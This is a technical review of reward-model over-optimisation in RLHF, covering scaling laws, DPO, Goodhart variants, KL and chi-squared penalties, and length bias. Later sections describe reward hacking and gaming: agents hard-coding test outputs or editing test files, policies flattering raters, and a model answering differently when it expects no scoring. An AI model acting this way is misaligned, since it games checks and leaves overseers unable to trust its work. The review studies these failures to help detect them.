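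It can be hard to estimate the position of the peak even roughly from the formula for reinforcement learning, because it depends exponentially on $a/b$. If the true value of $b$ is 0.5 but a developer estimates it as one third, the formula puts the peak at 54.6 nats. Training that far would lose the entire gain.

### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning compared

Reinforcement learning moves the policy much further from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, than best-of-n does. Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward both rose and fell at larger KL divergences with PPO. The KL divergence of best-of-n grows roughly with $\log n$, whereas each PPO step builds on the one before, and without a KL penalty its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

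A limit in nats that suits one method may therefore be wrong for the other. KL measures all movement, including changes that affect neither reward, while a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter a policy's behaviour. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL is a good measure of progress within one method but a poor way to compare methods.

PPO and best-of-n look much more alike when compared by proxy reward. PPO at first needed a higher proxy reward than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward peaked higher.

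### Reward-model size, data and policy size

Larger reward models could be optimised further before the gold reward began to fall. With the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters and the data at 90,000 comparisons, the constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, $a$ stayed almost the same and $b$ fell as the reward model grew. In the formula, a smaller $b$ makes the peak later and higher. In the illustration above, reducing $b$ from 0.5 to 0.45 moves the peak from 7.4 to 11.5 nats and raises it from 1.36 to 1.53. Because the trend is smooth, researchers can estimate the peak gold reward for a large reward model from experiments on smaller ones.

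More comparisons also raised the gold reward and reduced over-optimisation, though the constants followed a less regular pattern. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Guessing gives an average training penalty of 0.693, and a single pass over 2,000 comparisons reduced it only to 0.686 on held-out data. More training on the same comparisons was no substitute for new ones. Four passes over the 2,000 comparisons reached 0.684 and left the gold reward after optimisation unchanged, while one pass over 8,000 comparisons reached 0.655 and did substantially better.

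Larger reward models did not need noticeably fewer comparisons to pass this threshold. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding contradicts other results inside OpenAI and may be specific to their setup. They also suspected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out data would withstand optimisation equally well, even if one had more parameters and the other more training data, but found only weak evidence for this.

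*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that the size of the policy mattered less than expected. It compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, both tuned against the same 12-million-parameter reward model, and found similar results with a 3-billion-parameter reward model. The larger policy started with better replies and so gained less from tuning. Its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL as the smaller policy's, although a larger policy might be expected to exploit the reward model's mistakes sooner. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same. With only two policy sizes, the experiment could easily have missed a trend.

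### The KL penalty as early stopping

The KL penalty is meant to keep replies where the reward model's scores are reliable, so one might hope that a penalised policy would find better replies than an unpenalised one at the same distance from the initial policy.

Gao and colleagues found no such benefit when they trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a reward model of the same size, using several strengths of penalty. At any given KL, the gold reward was about the same whatever the strength. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller KL, much like stopping an unpenalised run early. The penalty did raise the *proxy* reward at a given KL, so it widened the gap between the two rewards.

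On this evidence, the penalty protects the policy only if its strength stops training near the peak. A weak penalty can let the policy settle well past the peak. But Gao and colleagues caution that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training algorithm, which they mostly left at default values. PPO's small steps seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty did, and they don't know why.

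### The same curve without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this prevents over-optimisation.

They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which penalise errors on the comparisons with different formulas. With each method, they trained policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of $\beta$ to vary how far the policy could move from the reference policy. Their gold standard was how often GPT-4 preferred a policy's summaries to those in the dataset.

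With all three methods, the win rate followed the familiar pattern of rising and then falling as KL increased. IPO was the least prone to over-optimisation, and its largest policy showed little or none. The researchers also measured distance by how much less probable the preferred summaries had become under the tuned policy, and found the same pattern.

Many of the policies that moved furthest performed best after seeing only a quarter of the comparisons, then got worse. By then they had not seen any comparison twice, so memorising repeated examples can't explain the decline.

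A policy can fit the comparisons and still favour replies that nobody judged. In an example from Rafailov and colleagues, a prompt has three possible replies, A, B and C. One labeller prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody judges C. DPO then requires only that the policy make A and B equally probable. The policy can do this by splitting all the probability between A and B, or by giving nearly all of it to C. In a slightly larger artificial example, the researchers found that all three methods moved substantial probability to replies that appeared in no comparison.

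Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fit the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-n formula, fit about equally well. The evidence that win rates rise and then fall is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the logarithm in the reinforcement learning formula.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested a version of DPO that collects new comparisons throughout training. The policy writes two stories for each prompt, a language model acting as judge picks the better one, and DPO updates the policy. The judges had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and learned from the verdicts of a gold judge with 32 billion. Some judges gave a verdict immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first.

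Again the gold rating could fall while the proxy rating rose. When training a policy against a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge of the same size, the gold Elo rating peaked at 803 and had dropped to 501 by step 460. Larger judges generally led to better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy, which agrees with what Gao and colleagues found for reward models.

The three studies disagree about how policy size affects over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues saw little effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that their smallest policy over-optimised almost immediately, while the largest was more resistant. Raychev and colleagues, who used reasoning judges, found that the largest policy peaked first, at about step 130. A policy half its size peaked at step 320, and the two smallest peaked near the end of the run.

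Differences in method may explain much of this. In DPO, one network is both the policy and the implicit reward model, so a small policy is also a small reward model, which Gao and colleagues would expect to do worse. Raychev and colleagues measured the peak in training steps rather than KL, and a policy that moves further in each step will peak after fewer steps even if the KL at the peak is the same.

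Their experiment also shows how much these curves depend on the gold standard. They trained one policy with a judge that gave verdicts immediately. When that policy's gold rating was at its highest, 94% of the stories they examined from it began with the same line. A human who read many of the stories would probably have recorded a decline earlier, but the gold judge compared only two at a time.

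### How much gain the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL that the policy may use, they argue that the attainable gain grows as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}.$$

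The smaller of the two quantities, the number of comparisons or the amount of movement allowed, sets the limit, and increasing the other doesn't help.

The proof uses a simplified model in which each possible reply's gold reward is drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. For each prompt, a random fraction $p$ of the replies is relevant. The comparisons indicate, sometimes wrongly, which of two replies has the higher reward.

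KL divergence limits the gain in reward because excellent replies are rare. Roughly $e^{-z^2/2}$ of replies are at least $z$ standard deviations above average, so a policy that gives only those replies is about $z^2/2$ nats from the original policy. A policy limited to $K$ nats can therefore reach $z = \sqrt{2K}$, and its gain can't exceed $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. This matches the early part of Gao and colleagues' curve for best-of-n, where the gold reward rises in proportion to $d$.

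The limit from data arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different replies, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other reply, so on average choosing one brings no gain. The most a policy can do is pick the best of the relevant replies in the data. The highest of $m$ values from a normal distribution is, on average, at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean, which leads to the combined bound

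$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come within a factor of about 1.4 of this bound when $M$ and $K$ are large. They use all the comparisons on a group of about $\sqrt{2M}$ replies, pairing each with every other, so that the results rank the whole group. The policy then picks the highest-ranked relevant reply.

The result suggests that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons would justify about 2.3 more nats. It doesn't determine the budget's absolute size, because nobody knows $p$ for a real language model. It also doesn't explain why the gold reward falls, since a cap on the gain is equally compatible with a plateau.

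Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They collected 600 replies to each of 1,000 prompts from a fixed 4-billion-parameter policy and paired them off, which gave 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. For each proxy, they applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward across all values of n. They repeated the test with exponential tilting, which reweights the stored replies as the ideal solution to the RLHF objective would.

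With the smallest proxy and error-free labels, a curve of the form $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$ accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward under best-of-n. A straight line in $M$ accounted for only 57.1%, and a curve in $\sqrt{M}$ for 80.3%. For the larger proxies, the first curve accounted for between 97% and 99% of the variation. When the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels, this dropped to 95–96%.

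These results are good evidence that returns diminish sharply, but weaker evidence for the square root. A curve in plain $\log M$ accounted for 99.0% of the variation with the smallest proxy, and fit very slightly better than the proposed formula when the labels were noisy. With the two larger proxies and error-free labels, the square-root version fit significantly better. The gold scores were not normally distributed on four prompts the researchers examined, so the formula seems to hold even where the proof's assumptions do not.

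Increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ only about 1.4-fold, from 2.53 to 3.55. Raising it by the same factor again would take about 60 billion comparisons. The gain can grow by a different factor, because the fitted curve also contains the constant $a$, but each further increase requires far more data than the one before.

Part of the improvement may come from more varied prompts rather than more comparisons. Aouad and colleagues kept 300 comparisons per prompt and increased $M$ by adding prompts, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. A developer who collected more comparisons on the same prompts might see less benefit.

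These experiments didn't train the policy, since best-of-n and exponential tilting only select or reweight replies from a fixed one. Aouad and colleagues list policy training and human preferences among the things still to test. They also leave open what happens when developers repeat the RLHF cycle and choose new comparisons based on earlier results. The proof assumes that the choice of pairs doesn't depend on the rewards, so its limit on the gain may not apply in that case.

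## Why a rising score stops meaning better answers

The gold reward falls only if optimisation replaces good replies with worse ones that score higher. This pattern is called Goodhart's law, but the name doesn't explain why it happens. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone relies on them for control. People have since applied his name to different kinds of failure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four causes: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. These often occur together, but each leaves different evidence.

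### Regressional: noise in the score

A reply can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Picking the highest-scoring replies selects for both, so on average their scores overstate their quality. For example, a reward model's score might change slightly when a reply uses "begin" instead of "start". The top scorer among thousands of replies probably owes part of its score to word choices like this, which don't make it a better reply.

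Gao and colleagues calculate the size of this effect. Suppose the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and that the gold reward and the noise both follow normal distributions with an average of zero. Replies with a proxy reward of $s$ then have an average gold reward of

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gold} \mid \text{proxy} = s] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}\; s.$$

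If the gold reward has a variance of 4 and the noise a variance of 1, 80% of the expected gain in proxy reward is real. With best-of-n at n = 1,000, the chosen reply has an average proxy reward of about 7.2 and an average gold reward of about 5.8. Choosing by the gold reward itself would give about 6.5, so the noise lowers the average gold reward by about 0.7, which is less than the gap of about 1.4 between proxy and gold.

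Noise of this kind can't make the gold reward fall, because the fraction is always positive. Even if the noise had 99 times the variance of the gold reward, each extra point of proxy reward would still add 0.01 points of gold reward on average. Best-of-n and the ideal solution to the RLHF objective both favour replies only according to their proxy reward, so the average gold reward stays a fixed fraction of the average proxy reward and rises with it. Since Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall, either the noise in their reward models broke these assumptions or something else caused the fall.

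To test whether noise alone is responsible, a developer can plot gold reward against proxy reward for the reference policy's replies and fit a line. If it is, the tuned policy's replies will scatter around the same line. Gold rewards consistently below the line point to another cause.

### Extremal: replies unlike the training data

Extremal failure occurs when optimisation reaches replies so unusual that the old relationship between score and quality no longer holds. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens regressional failure to interpolation and extremal failure to extrapolation. It describes extremal failure as harder to anticipate, because behaviour can change sharply with little or no warning.

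Extremal failure can occur when a reward model learns too simple a relationship. Suppose quality depends only on length, and a reply of $L$ hundred words has quality $2L - L^2/4$. Labellers compare only replies of 100 to 200 words, and the reward model fits a straight line to quality over that range.

| Length in words | 100 | 200 | 400 | 600 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 1.75 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
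| Reward model's score | 1.75 | 3 | 5.5 | 8 | 10.5 |

This reward model has no noise and ranks every pair in its training range correctly. Within that range the line and the true curve never differ by more than about 0.06, so the labellers' choices would barely reveal the mistake. But a policy tuned on the score would lengthen its replies past the best length, 400 words, until they were worse than the ones it started with.

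The relationship between score and answer quality can also change outright. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that under-reads in winds stronger than it was designed for. Similarly, if a reward model could read only the first 1,000 words of a reply, a longer reply could end in nonsense without losing any reward.

Gao and colleagues expect extremal failure to be the main reason the gold reward fell in their experiments. They attribute the constant $b$ in their formulas mostly to extremal failure, and the shortfall of $a$ below the slope of the proxy reward to noise. On this reading, $b$ was smaller for larger reward models because those models scored unfamiliar replies more accurately. This interpretation of the fitted curves is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

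A direct test is to compare how well scores track quality before and after tuning. *Correlated Proxies* did this for a language model and four simulated tasks. In all five, proxy and true reward were correlated on the reference policy's behaviour, and the correlation broke down after unrestrained optimisation. One task was to control a few self-driving cars to shorten everyone's commute, with average speed as the proxy. The trained cars blocked the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic already on the motorway moved freely while the cars waiting on the ramps stood still. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so speed had been a good guide to commuting time until training began.

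### Causal: features that accompany quality

Causal failure occurs when a policy changes something that normally accompanies quality but doesn't produce it. In an example from Gao and colleagues, informative answers tend to be longer and better, so the reward model learns to favour length. The policy can then raise its score by padding its answers. Extra length did improve short replies in the table above, but it never improves answers in this example.

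Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate the simplest form of this problem with a teacher who changes students' grades. The grades go up, but the students haven't learned any more.

Developers can test for causal failure by editing replies, for example by padding short ones with ordinary phrases to a length common in the training data. If the score rises but the quality doesn't, the reward model is rewarding length itself. Extremal failure is an unlikely explanation, because neither the length nor the wording is unusual.

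Manheim and Garrabrant reserve the term "causal" for cases where someone intervenes rather than chooses among existing options. If a model has already written several replies, the longest is probably one of the more informative. Best-of-n only selects among such replies, so it should be less vulnerable to causal failure than reinforcement learning, which can teach the policy to pad its replies. Gao and colleagues also apply the term to selection, and expected causal failure to look much like noise in their curves.

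### Adversarial: a policy with other goals

Adversarial failure requires an agent whose goals differ from those of the people using the measure. In Manheim and Garrabrant's best-known example, a possibly untrue story about colonial India, the British authorities offered a bounty for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it.

Reward-based tuning resembles the bounty, since developers supply the incentive and the policy changes in response. But then almost any failure of a tuned policy would be adversarial. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful. It also questions defining the category in terms of agents when at least the regressional and extremal cases have statistical definitions.

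Gao and colleagues use a narrower definition, in which the policy actively manipulates the proxy. For example, a language model might work out which reward model was scoring it, exploit that model's known weaknesses, and answer differently when it expected no scoring. A developer could test for this by asking the same question while varying what the prompt reveals about the scoring. Answers aimed at the scorer should change with that information, whereas a habit such as padding should persist. Finding no change would be weak evidence against manipulation, because a capable policy might disregard the information.

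In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought their models were not powerful enough for adversarial strategies. They warned that their curves might not apply to models that were powerful enough.

### The argument for a KL penalty

The case for a KL penalty is that it keeps the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy low, so the policy still gives mostly replies that the reference policy commonly gives, and the reward model is fairly accurate on those replies.

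A reward model should be fairly accurate on common replies if its training data contains many like them. Its scores for those replies are still noisy, but ordinary noise doesn't make the gold reward fall.

However, a fairly low divergence is no guarantee of familiar replies. Suppose the reference policy gives a certain bad answer one time in a million, and the reward model mistakenly scores it at 30. All the other answers score about 1. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, so with $\beta = 1$ the weights are

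$$10^{-6} \times e^{30} \approx 10{,}700{,}000 \quad \text{for the bad answer, and} \quad e^{1} \approx 2.7 \quad \text{for all the others together.}$$

The tuned policy gives the bad answer almost every time, with about one exception in four million. Its KL divergence from the original policy is only about 14 nats, because KL depends on the logarithm of the change in probability, and the natural logarithm of a millionfold increase is 13.8. The reward rises by 29 and the penalty by about 14, so the change improves the training objective by about 15.

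A stronger penalty helps, but it also discourages real improvement. The bad answer's share is still 66% at $\beta = 2$ and drops to 1.6% at $\beta = 3$. At $\beta = 3$, however, the probability of a reply that is truly one point better than another rises by a factor of only 1.4 relative to the other, compared with 2.7 at $\beta = 1$. A fixed limit on the divergence doesn't solve the problem either. Under a limit of about 1 nat, the policy could still give the bad answer one time in ten and raise its average score from 1 to 3.9.

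Real training is slower to reach rare mistakes. Even 100,000 samples from the reference policy have only about a 10% chance of including this answer. The danger is greater when many different replies share the same flaw, because the policy can start learning the pattern once any one of them is sampled.

Whether the penalty keeps the divergence low depends on its strength, and in Gao and colleagues' experiments it worked only like early stopping.

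### When errors have heavy tails

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and study what happens when the error is heavy-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value $x$ shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of $x$. Extreme errors are then rare, but more common than under a light-tailed distribution such as the normal. Financial returns are a standard example of a heavy-tailed distribution.

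"Catastrophic Goodhart" proves that if proxy rewards are heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy can reach any target average reward while staying within any limit on KL divergence from the reference policy, however small. For example, suppose the chance of a proxy reward above $t$ is $1/t^3$. A policy that raises this chance to $10/t$ gets at least 10 points of its average reward from those replies. As $t$ grows, the KL divergence needed to do this shrinks towards zero.

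- With $t$ = 1,000, the policy raises these replies from one in a billion to 1%, at a cost of 0.15 nats.
- With $t$ = 1,000,000, it raises them from one in $10^{18}$ to 0.001%, at a cost of 0.0003 nats.

As $t$ grows, the KL divergence shrinks towards zero while the gain stays at 10 points or more. If the chance were $e^{-t}$ instead, the same gain would require a divergence of about 10 nats at any large $t$. With a normal distribution, the required divergence would grow with $t$.

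If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference policy can't be much better than it. The policy can therefore earn an enormous proxy reward without any real improvement, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. Despite the name, the policy need not be worse than the reference policy. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal determines which form applies. Kwa and colleagues' theorem is closer to the weak form.

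The theorem proves that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. With a heavy-tailed reward, the total $Z(x)$ in the ideal solution is infinite for every $\beta$, so the objective has no best policy and the outcome depends on the details of training. Kwa and colleagues think a useless policy is likely when developers hold the KL at a fixed value, as Ziegler and colleagues did by adjusting the penalty during training. Once the reward is very large, a policy gains more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by keeping its other replies good.

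Light-tailed errors are much less harmful if they are also independent of the true reward. The ideal solution's weight is $\exp(\text{true}/\beta)$ times $\exp(\text{error}/\beta)$. Because the two factors are independent, the policy's average true reward at a given $\beta$ is the same as with a perfect reward model. The error only adds to the KL, by 25% with the variances of 4 and 1 used earlier. Kwa and colleagues prove that with such errors, true reward grows without limit as $\beta$ falls towards zero, if the reference policy's true reward has no upper bound.

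### What real reward models look like

Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the score distributions of two public reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 replies from Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores for random text were roughly normal, as were Starling's scores for the chat replies. The result for Starling on random text was ambiguous.

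Since 16,000 samples would probably miss a one-in-a-million reply, they also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The highest-scoring sequence was so improbable under Llama that using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The bad answer in the earlier example was far more dangerous because it was more probable and more overrated.

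This is reassuring about those two models, but the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, and it measured the whole reward rather than the error alone. A light-tailed reward suggests light-tailed errors but doesn't prove them. A KL penalty can also fail without heavy tails. No real reward model is strictly heavy-tailed, since it can score only finitely many texts, yet a single score of 30 was enough to cause the failure in the example.

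The measurements suggest that reward models have light-tailed errors, which cause no over-optimisation if they are independent of quality. Yet Gao and colleagues saw a lot of over-optimisation in their earlier experiments. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors do depend on quality, and that replies the reward model greatly overrates tend to be bad. They also say OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier-tailed errors than the public ones.

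Kwa and colleagues give an example in which dependence between the error and the true reward undoes the guarantee, even though the errors average zero at every level of quality. The true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Replies within one standard deviation of the average have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other replies have no error. A reply with a proxy reward of 10 is then almost certainly an ordinary reply with an error of about 9, because a true reward of 10 is far rarer than an error that large. They state that the average true reward approaches 0 as selection gets stronger. It actually approaches 1, because the best ordinary replies need the smallest errors to reach a high proxy reward, but selection still stops helping. If the largest errors belonged to bad replies instead, the true reward would fall.

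### A stricter penalty

*Correlated Proxies*, which first appeared a few months before the work of Kwa and colleagues, proposes replacing KL with another measure of distance, the chi-squared divergence. It averages the ratio between a reply's new and old probabilities, without taking the logarithm as KL does, and subtracts 1:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] - 1.$$

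For a policy that always gives the one-in-a-million answer, KL is 14 nats but chi-squared is about a million.

Let $r$ be the correlation between proxy and true reward on the reference policy's behaviour, and measure both rewards in standard deviations. The proxy is then $r$ times the true reward plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward. No policy can raise the average of the remainder by more than $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Any further gain in the proxy must come from the true reward, so

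$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The result holds whenever the variances are finite, even if the errors are heavy-tailed or not independent. It suggests subtracting a multiple of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ from the reward. In the earlier example, a coefficient of 0.03 would subtract 30 points for always giving the bad answer, which is more than the 29 points that answer gains. The same penalty would subtract only 0.04 points for raising the probability of a group of good replies from 10% to 50%. A KL penalty with $\beta = 2.1$ would subtract about 1.07 points for that improvement and would still let the policy give the bad answer half the time.

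But the guarantee is weak at the distances researchers commonly study. Chi-squared is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}} - 1$, which is about 22,000 when KL is 10 nats. Even with a correlation of 0.9, the proxy would have to rise by about 65 standard deviations before the bound guaranteed any true gain. Best-of-n at a similar distance raises the proxy by about four standard deviations if scores are normally distributed. At those distances, the case for chi-squared depends on experiments.

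The paper tested both penalties on a language model, with a larger reward model providing the true reward, and on the simulated tasks. These are the median true rewards over five runs for the language model and for a simulation of insulin dosing, using the best coefficient for each penalty:

| Training | Language model | Insulin dosing (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, no tuning | 16.37 | −72.6 |
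| No penalty | 9.16 | −599.0 |
| KL, on actions | 16.81 | −73.4 |
| Chi-squared, on actions | 16.94 | −74.8 |
| KL, on situations and actions | – | −48.9 |
| Chi-squared, on situations and actions | – | −47.6 |

For the language model, either penalty prevented a large loss. Chi-squared did slightly better than KL, but the difference of 0.13 is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs. Chi-squared's results varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.07. Picking the best coefficient requires knowing the true reward, which developers usually don't know.

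In the insulin task, what the penalty compared mattered much more. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step than the reference policy takes almost the same actions, but the patient's glucose gradually moves far outside the healthy range. A penalty that compares the situations the policies reach, as well as their actions, can detect this. For a chatbot giving a single reply, this penalty is equivalent to one that compares only actions. *Correlated Proxies* predicts that the two will differ when developers train language models over long conversations or with tools.

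### Agents that optimise without limit

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider an agent that knows its environment and fully maximises a fixed reward for outcomes. They give a lower bound on how much information about the designers' true preferences the reward must contain to keep the agent above a safety threshold. The bound is proportional to $1/p$, where $p$ is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. If each outcome is unlikely to be achievable, a reward that identifies one safe outcome isn't enough, and designers need to cover roughly $1/p$ alternatives. Marklund and colleagues suggest that there could be millions or billions of these for an agent maintaining an energy grid's software.

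Their theorem only partly fits ordinary fine-tuning. A chatbot can produce any reply, so if the outcome is the reply itself, $p$ is 1 and the bound can be as low as a few bits. The main theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of another, whereas reward models are useful because they generalise. A second theorem allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes, but none between groups. Marklund and colleagues leave for future work the usual case, in which developers train a system for a limited time and then deploy it without further changes.

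Their result on limited optimisation is more relevant to KL penalties. They show that, under a mild condition, even a reward with very little information about the designers' preferences can improve on a policy chosen without any such information, as long as a KL penalty keeps optimisation weak enough. This result, which they call Goldilocks' law, guarantees that a suitable reward and penalty strength exist, but developers still have to find them.

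## The ways a reward model is gamed

At least five terms describe systems that score well without doing what their designers wanted. The terms refer to different faults, each needing a different fix, though Wang and colleagues treat them as near-synonyms. Suppose a company trains a coding agent to repair programs and rewards it for every test a repaired program passes.

*Specification gaming*, the broadest term, covers any system that satisfies the wording of an objective while defeating its purpose. For example, a coding agent rewarded in training for passing tests might write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs, without repairing the program. This is also *reward hacking*, because the objective is a training reward. Specification gaming doesn't require a reward, since people can also satisfy the wording of a contract or a sales target while defeating its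 purpose.

*Over-optimisation* is a measured pattern in which the proxy reward rises while the gold reward falls. Rafailov and colleagues describe it as one form of reward hacking. Reward hacking can also occur without over-optimisation. For example, a chatbot that pads its answers while getting more facts right may still improve overall, so the gold reward keeps rising.

*Reward tampering* changes the process that computes the reward. For example, a coding agent might edit the test files so that every program passes. A chatbot that can only output text can't do this to a frozen reward model, so tampering is mainly a risk with agents that can use files and tools.

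*Goal misgeneralisation* can happen even if the reward is correct. Suppose every user who states a belief during training happens to be right. Correct replies then always agree with the user, and the reward model rightly gives them high scores. The policy may learn to agree rather than to be correct, which makes no difference until a user is wrong. A developer can check for this by using the reward model to score a reply that agrees with a user's mistake. A high score means the reward is at fault, while a low score suggests that the policy learned the wrong behaviour from a sound reward.

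### Three borderline cases

A policy is reward hacking when it keeps adding words after they have stopped helping, because the score still rises with length. A longer answer is not reward hacking if users prefer it for the extra information and the designers want informed users.

Giving raters the flattering answers they prefer is reward hacking if the designers wanted honest ones. It is hard to detect because the reward model has predicted the raters' choices correctly, and the same raters would probably say that the tuned policy had improved. A graph of their approval would show no over-optimisation, although a graph of accuracy might.

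A stock phrase may be harmless in one reply but tiresome when it appears in most of them. Labellers compare two replies at a time and a reward model scores one, so neither measures repetition across thousands of conversations. If the designers wanted variety, the policy as a whole is hacking the reward, even though no single reply is faulty. Baldo and colleagues found such stock openings and repeated themes.

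### Who makes the mistake

Wang and colleagues sort exploits by their target: surface features of the text, gaps in checking the reasoning, the judge, or the surrounding tools and files. They class both padding and flattery as surface features, yet the two can need different remedies. A more useful division separates the reward model's mistakes from the raters' mistakes.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three standards: what the designers truly want, what people approve when they judge replies in practice, and the reward used in training. For two replies to the same prompt, let $\Delta r^*$, $\Delta h$ and $\Delta r$ be the gaps between their scores under these three standards, in the same units. The total error in the reward then splits into two parts:

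$$\Delta r - \Delta r^* = \underbrace{(\Delta r - \Delta h)}_{\text{network error}} + \underbrace{(\Delta h - \Delta r^*)}_{\text{rater error}}.$$

A network error is a difference between the reward model's score and the one raters would give, while a rater error is a weakness in the raters' own judgement that an accurate reward model copies.

The gold model that Gao and colleagues used both supplied the labels and defined quality, so their curves reflect only network errors.

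### Length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied length in RLHF in detail in *A Long Way to Go*. They tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO, using preferences from three sources: human judgements of answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on the technical forum Stack Exchange (Stack), and artificial dialogues in which a language model deliberately wrote one better and one worse reply (RLCD).

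The researchers then grouped replies by length, in ranges of 20 tokens (words or parts of words), and compared rewards before and after tuning within each group. Any gain within a group must come from something other than length. They also trained policies without a reward model, giving the highest reward for hitting a target length.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens per reply, before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
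| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the untuned policy, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the untuned policy, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Labels that favour the longer reply | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain in reward came from longer replies. On Stack, a high share of the gain came from something other than length, which may be partly because the untuned policy's replies were already close to the length limit.

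The win rates come from language models acting as judges, which may favour long replies. They also don't show that judges care only about length. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight replies from the untuned model won just 48% of comparisons, even though those replies were longer than the length-only policy's. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive filler, so the policy reached its target length by being more descriptive. It is safer to conclude that the learned reward models added little beyond a one-line length rule.

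Most of the correlation between score and length looks like error in the reward models. WebGPT's labellers preferred the longer reply only 56% of the time. If scores and lengths are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.72 means the longer of two replies gets the higher score about 76% of the time. Some increase is expected, because scores lack the randomness of people's choices. But the researchers also tracked individual training pairs and found that the reward models gave most pairs nearly equal scores. Where the gap was wide, the longer reply usually scored higher, even when labellers had preferred the shorter one. The models learned little from many of the comparisons except length, which is easy to learn.

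Balancing the preference data by length had uneven effects. Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until longer and shorter replies won equally often at every difference in length. The correlation between reward and length disappeared on Stack and WebGPT but barely changed on RLCD, at 0.62. On Stack, the resulting policy wrote shorter replies that beat those of the ordinary PPO policy 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing.

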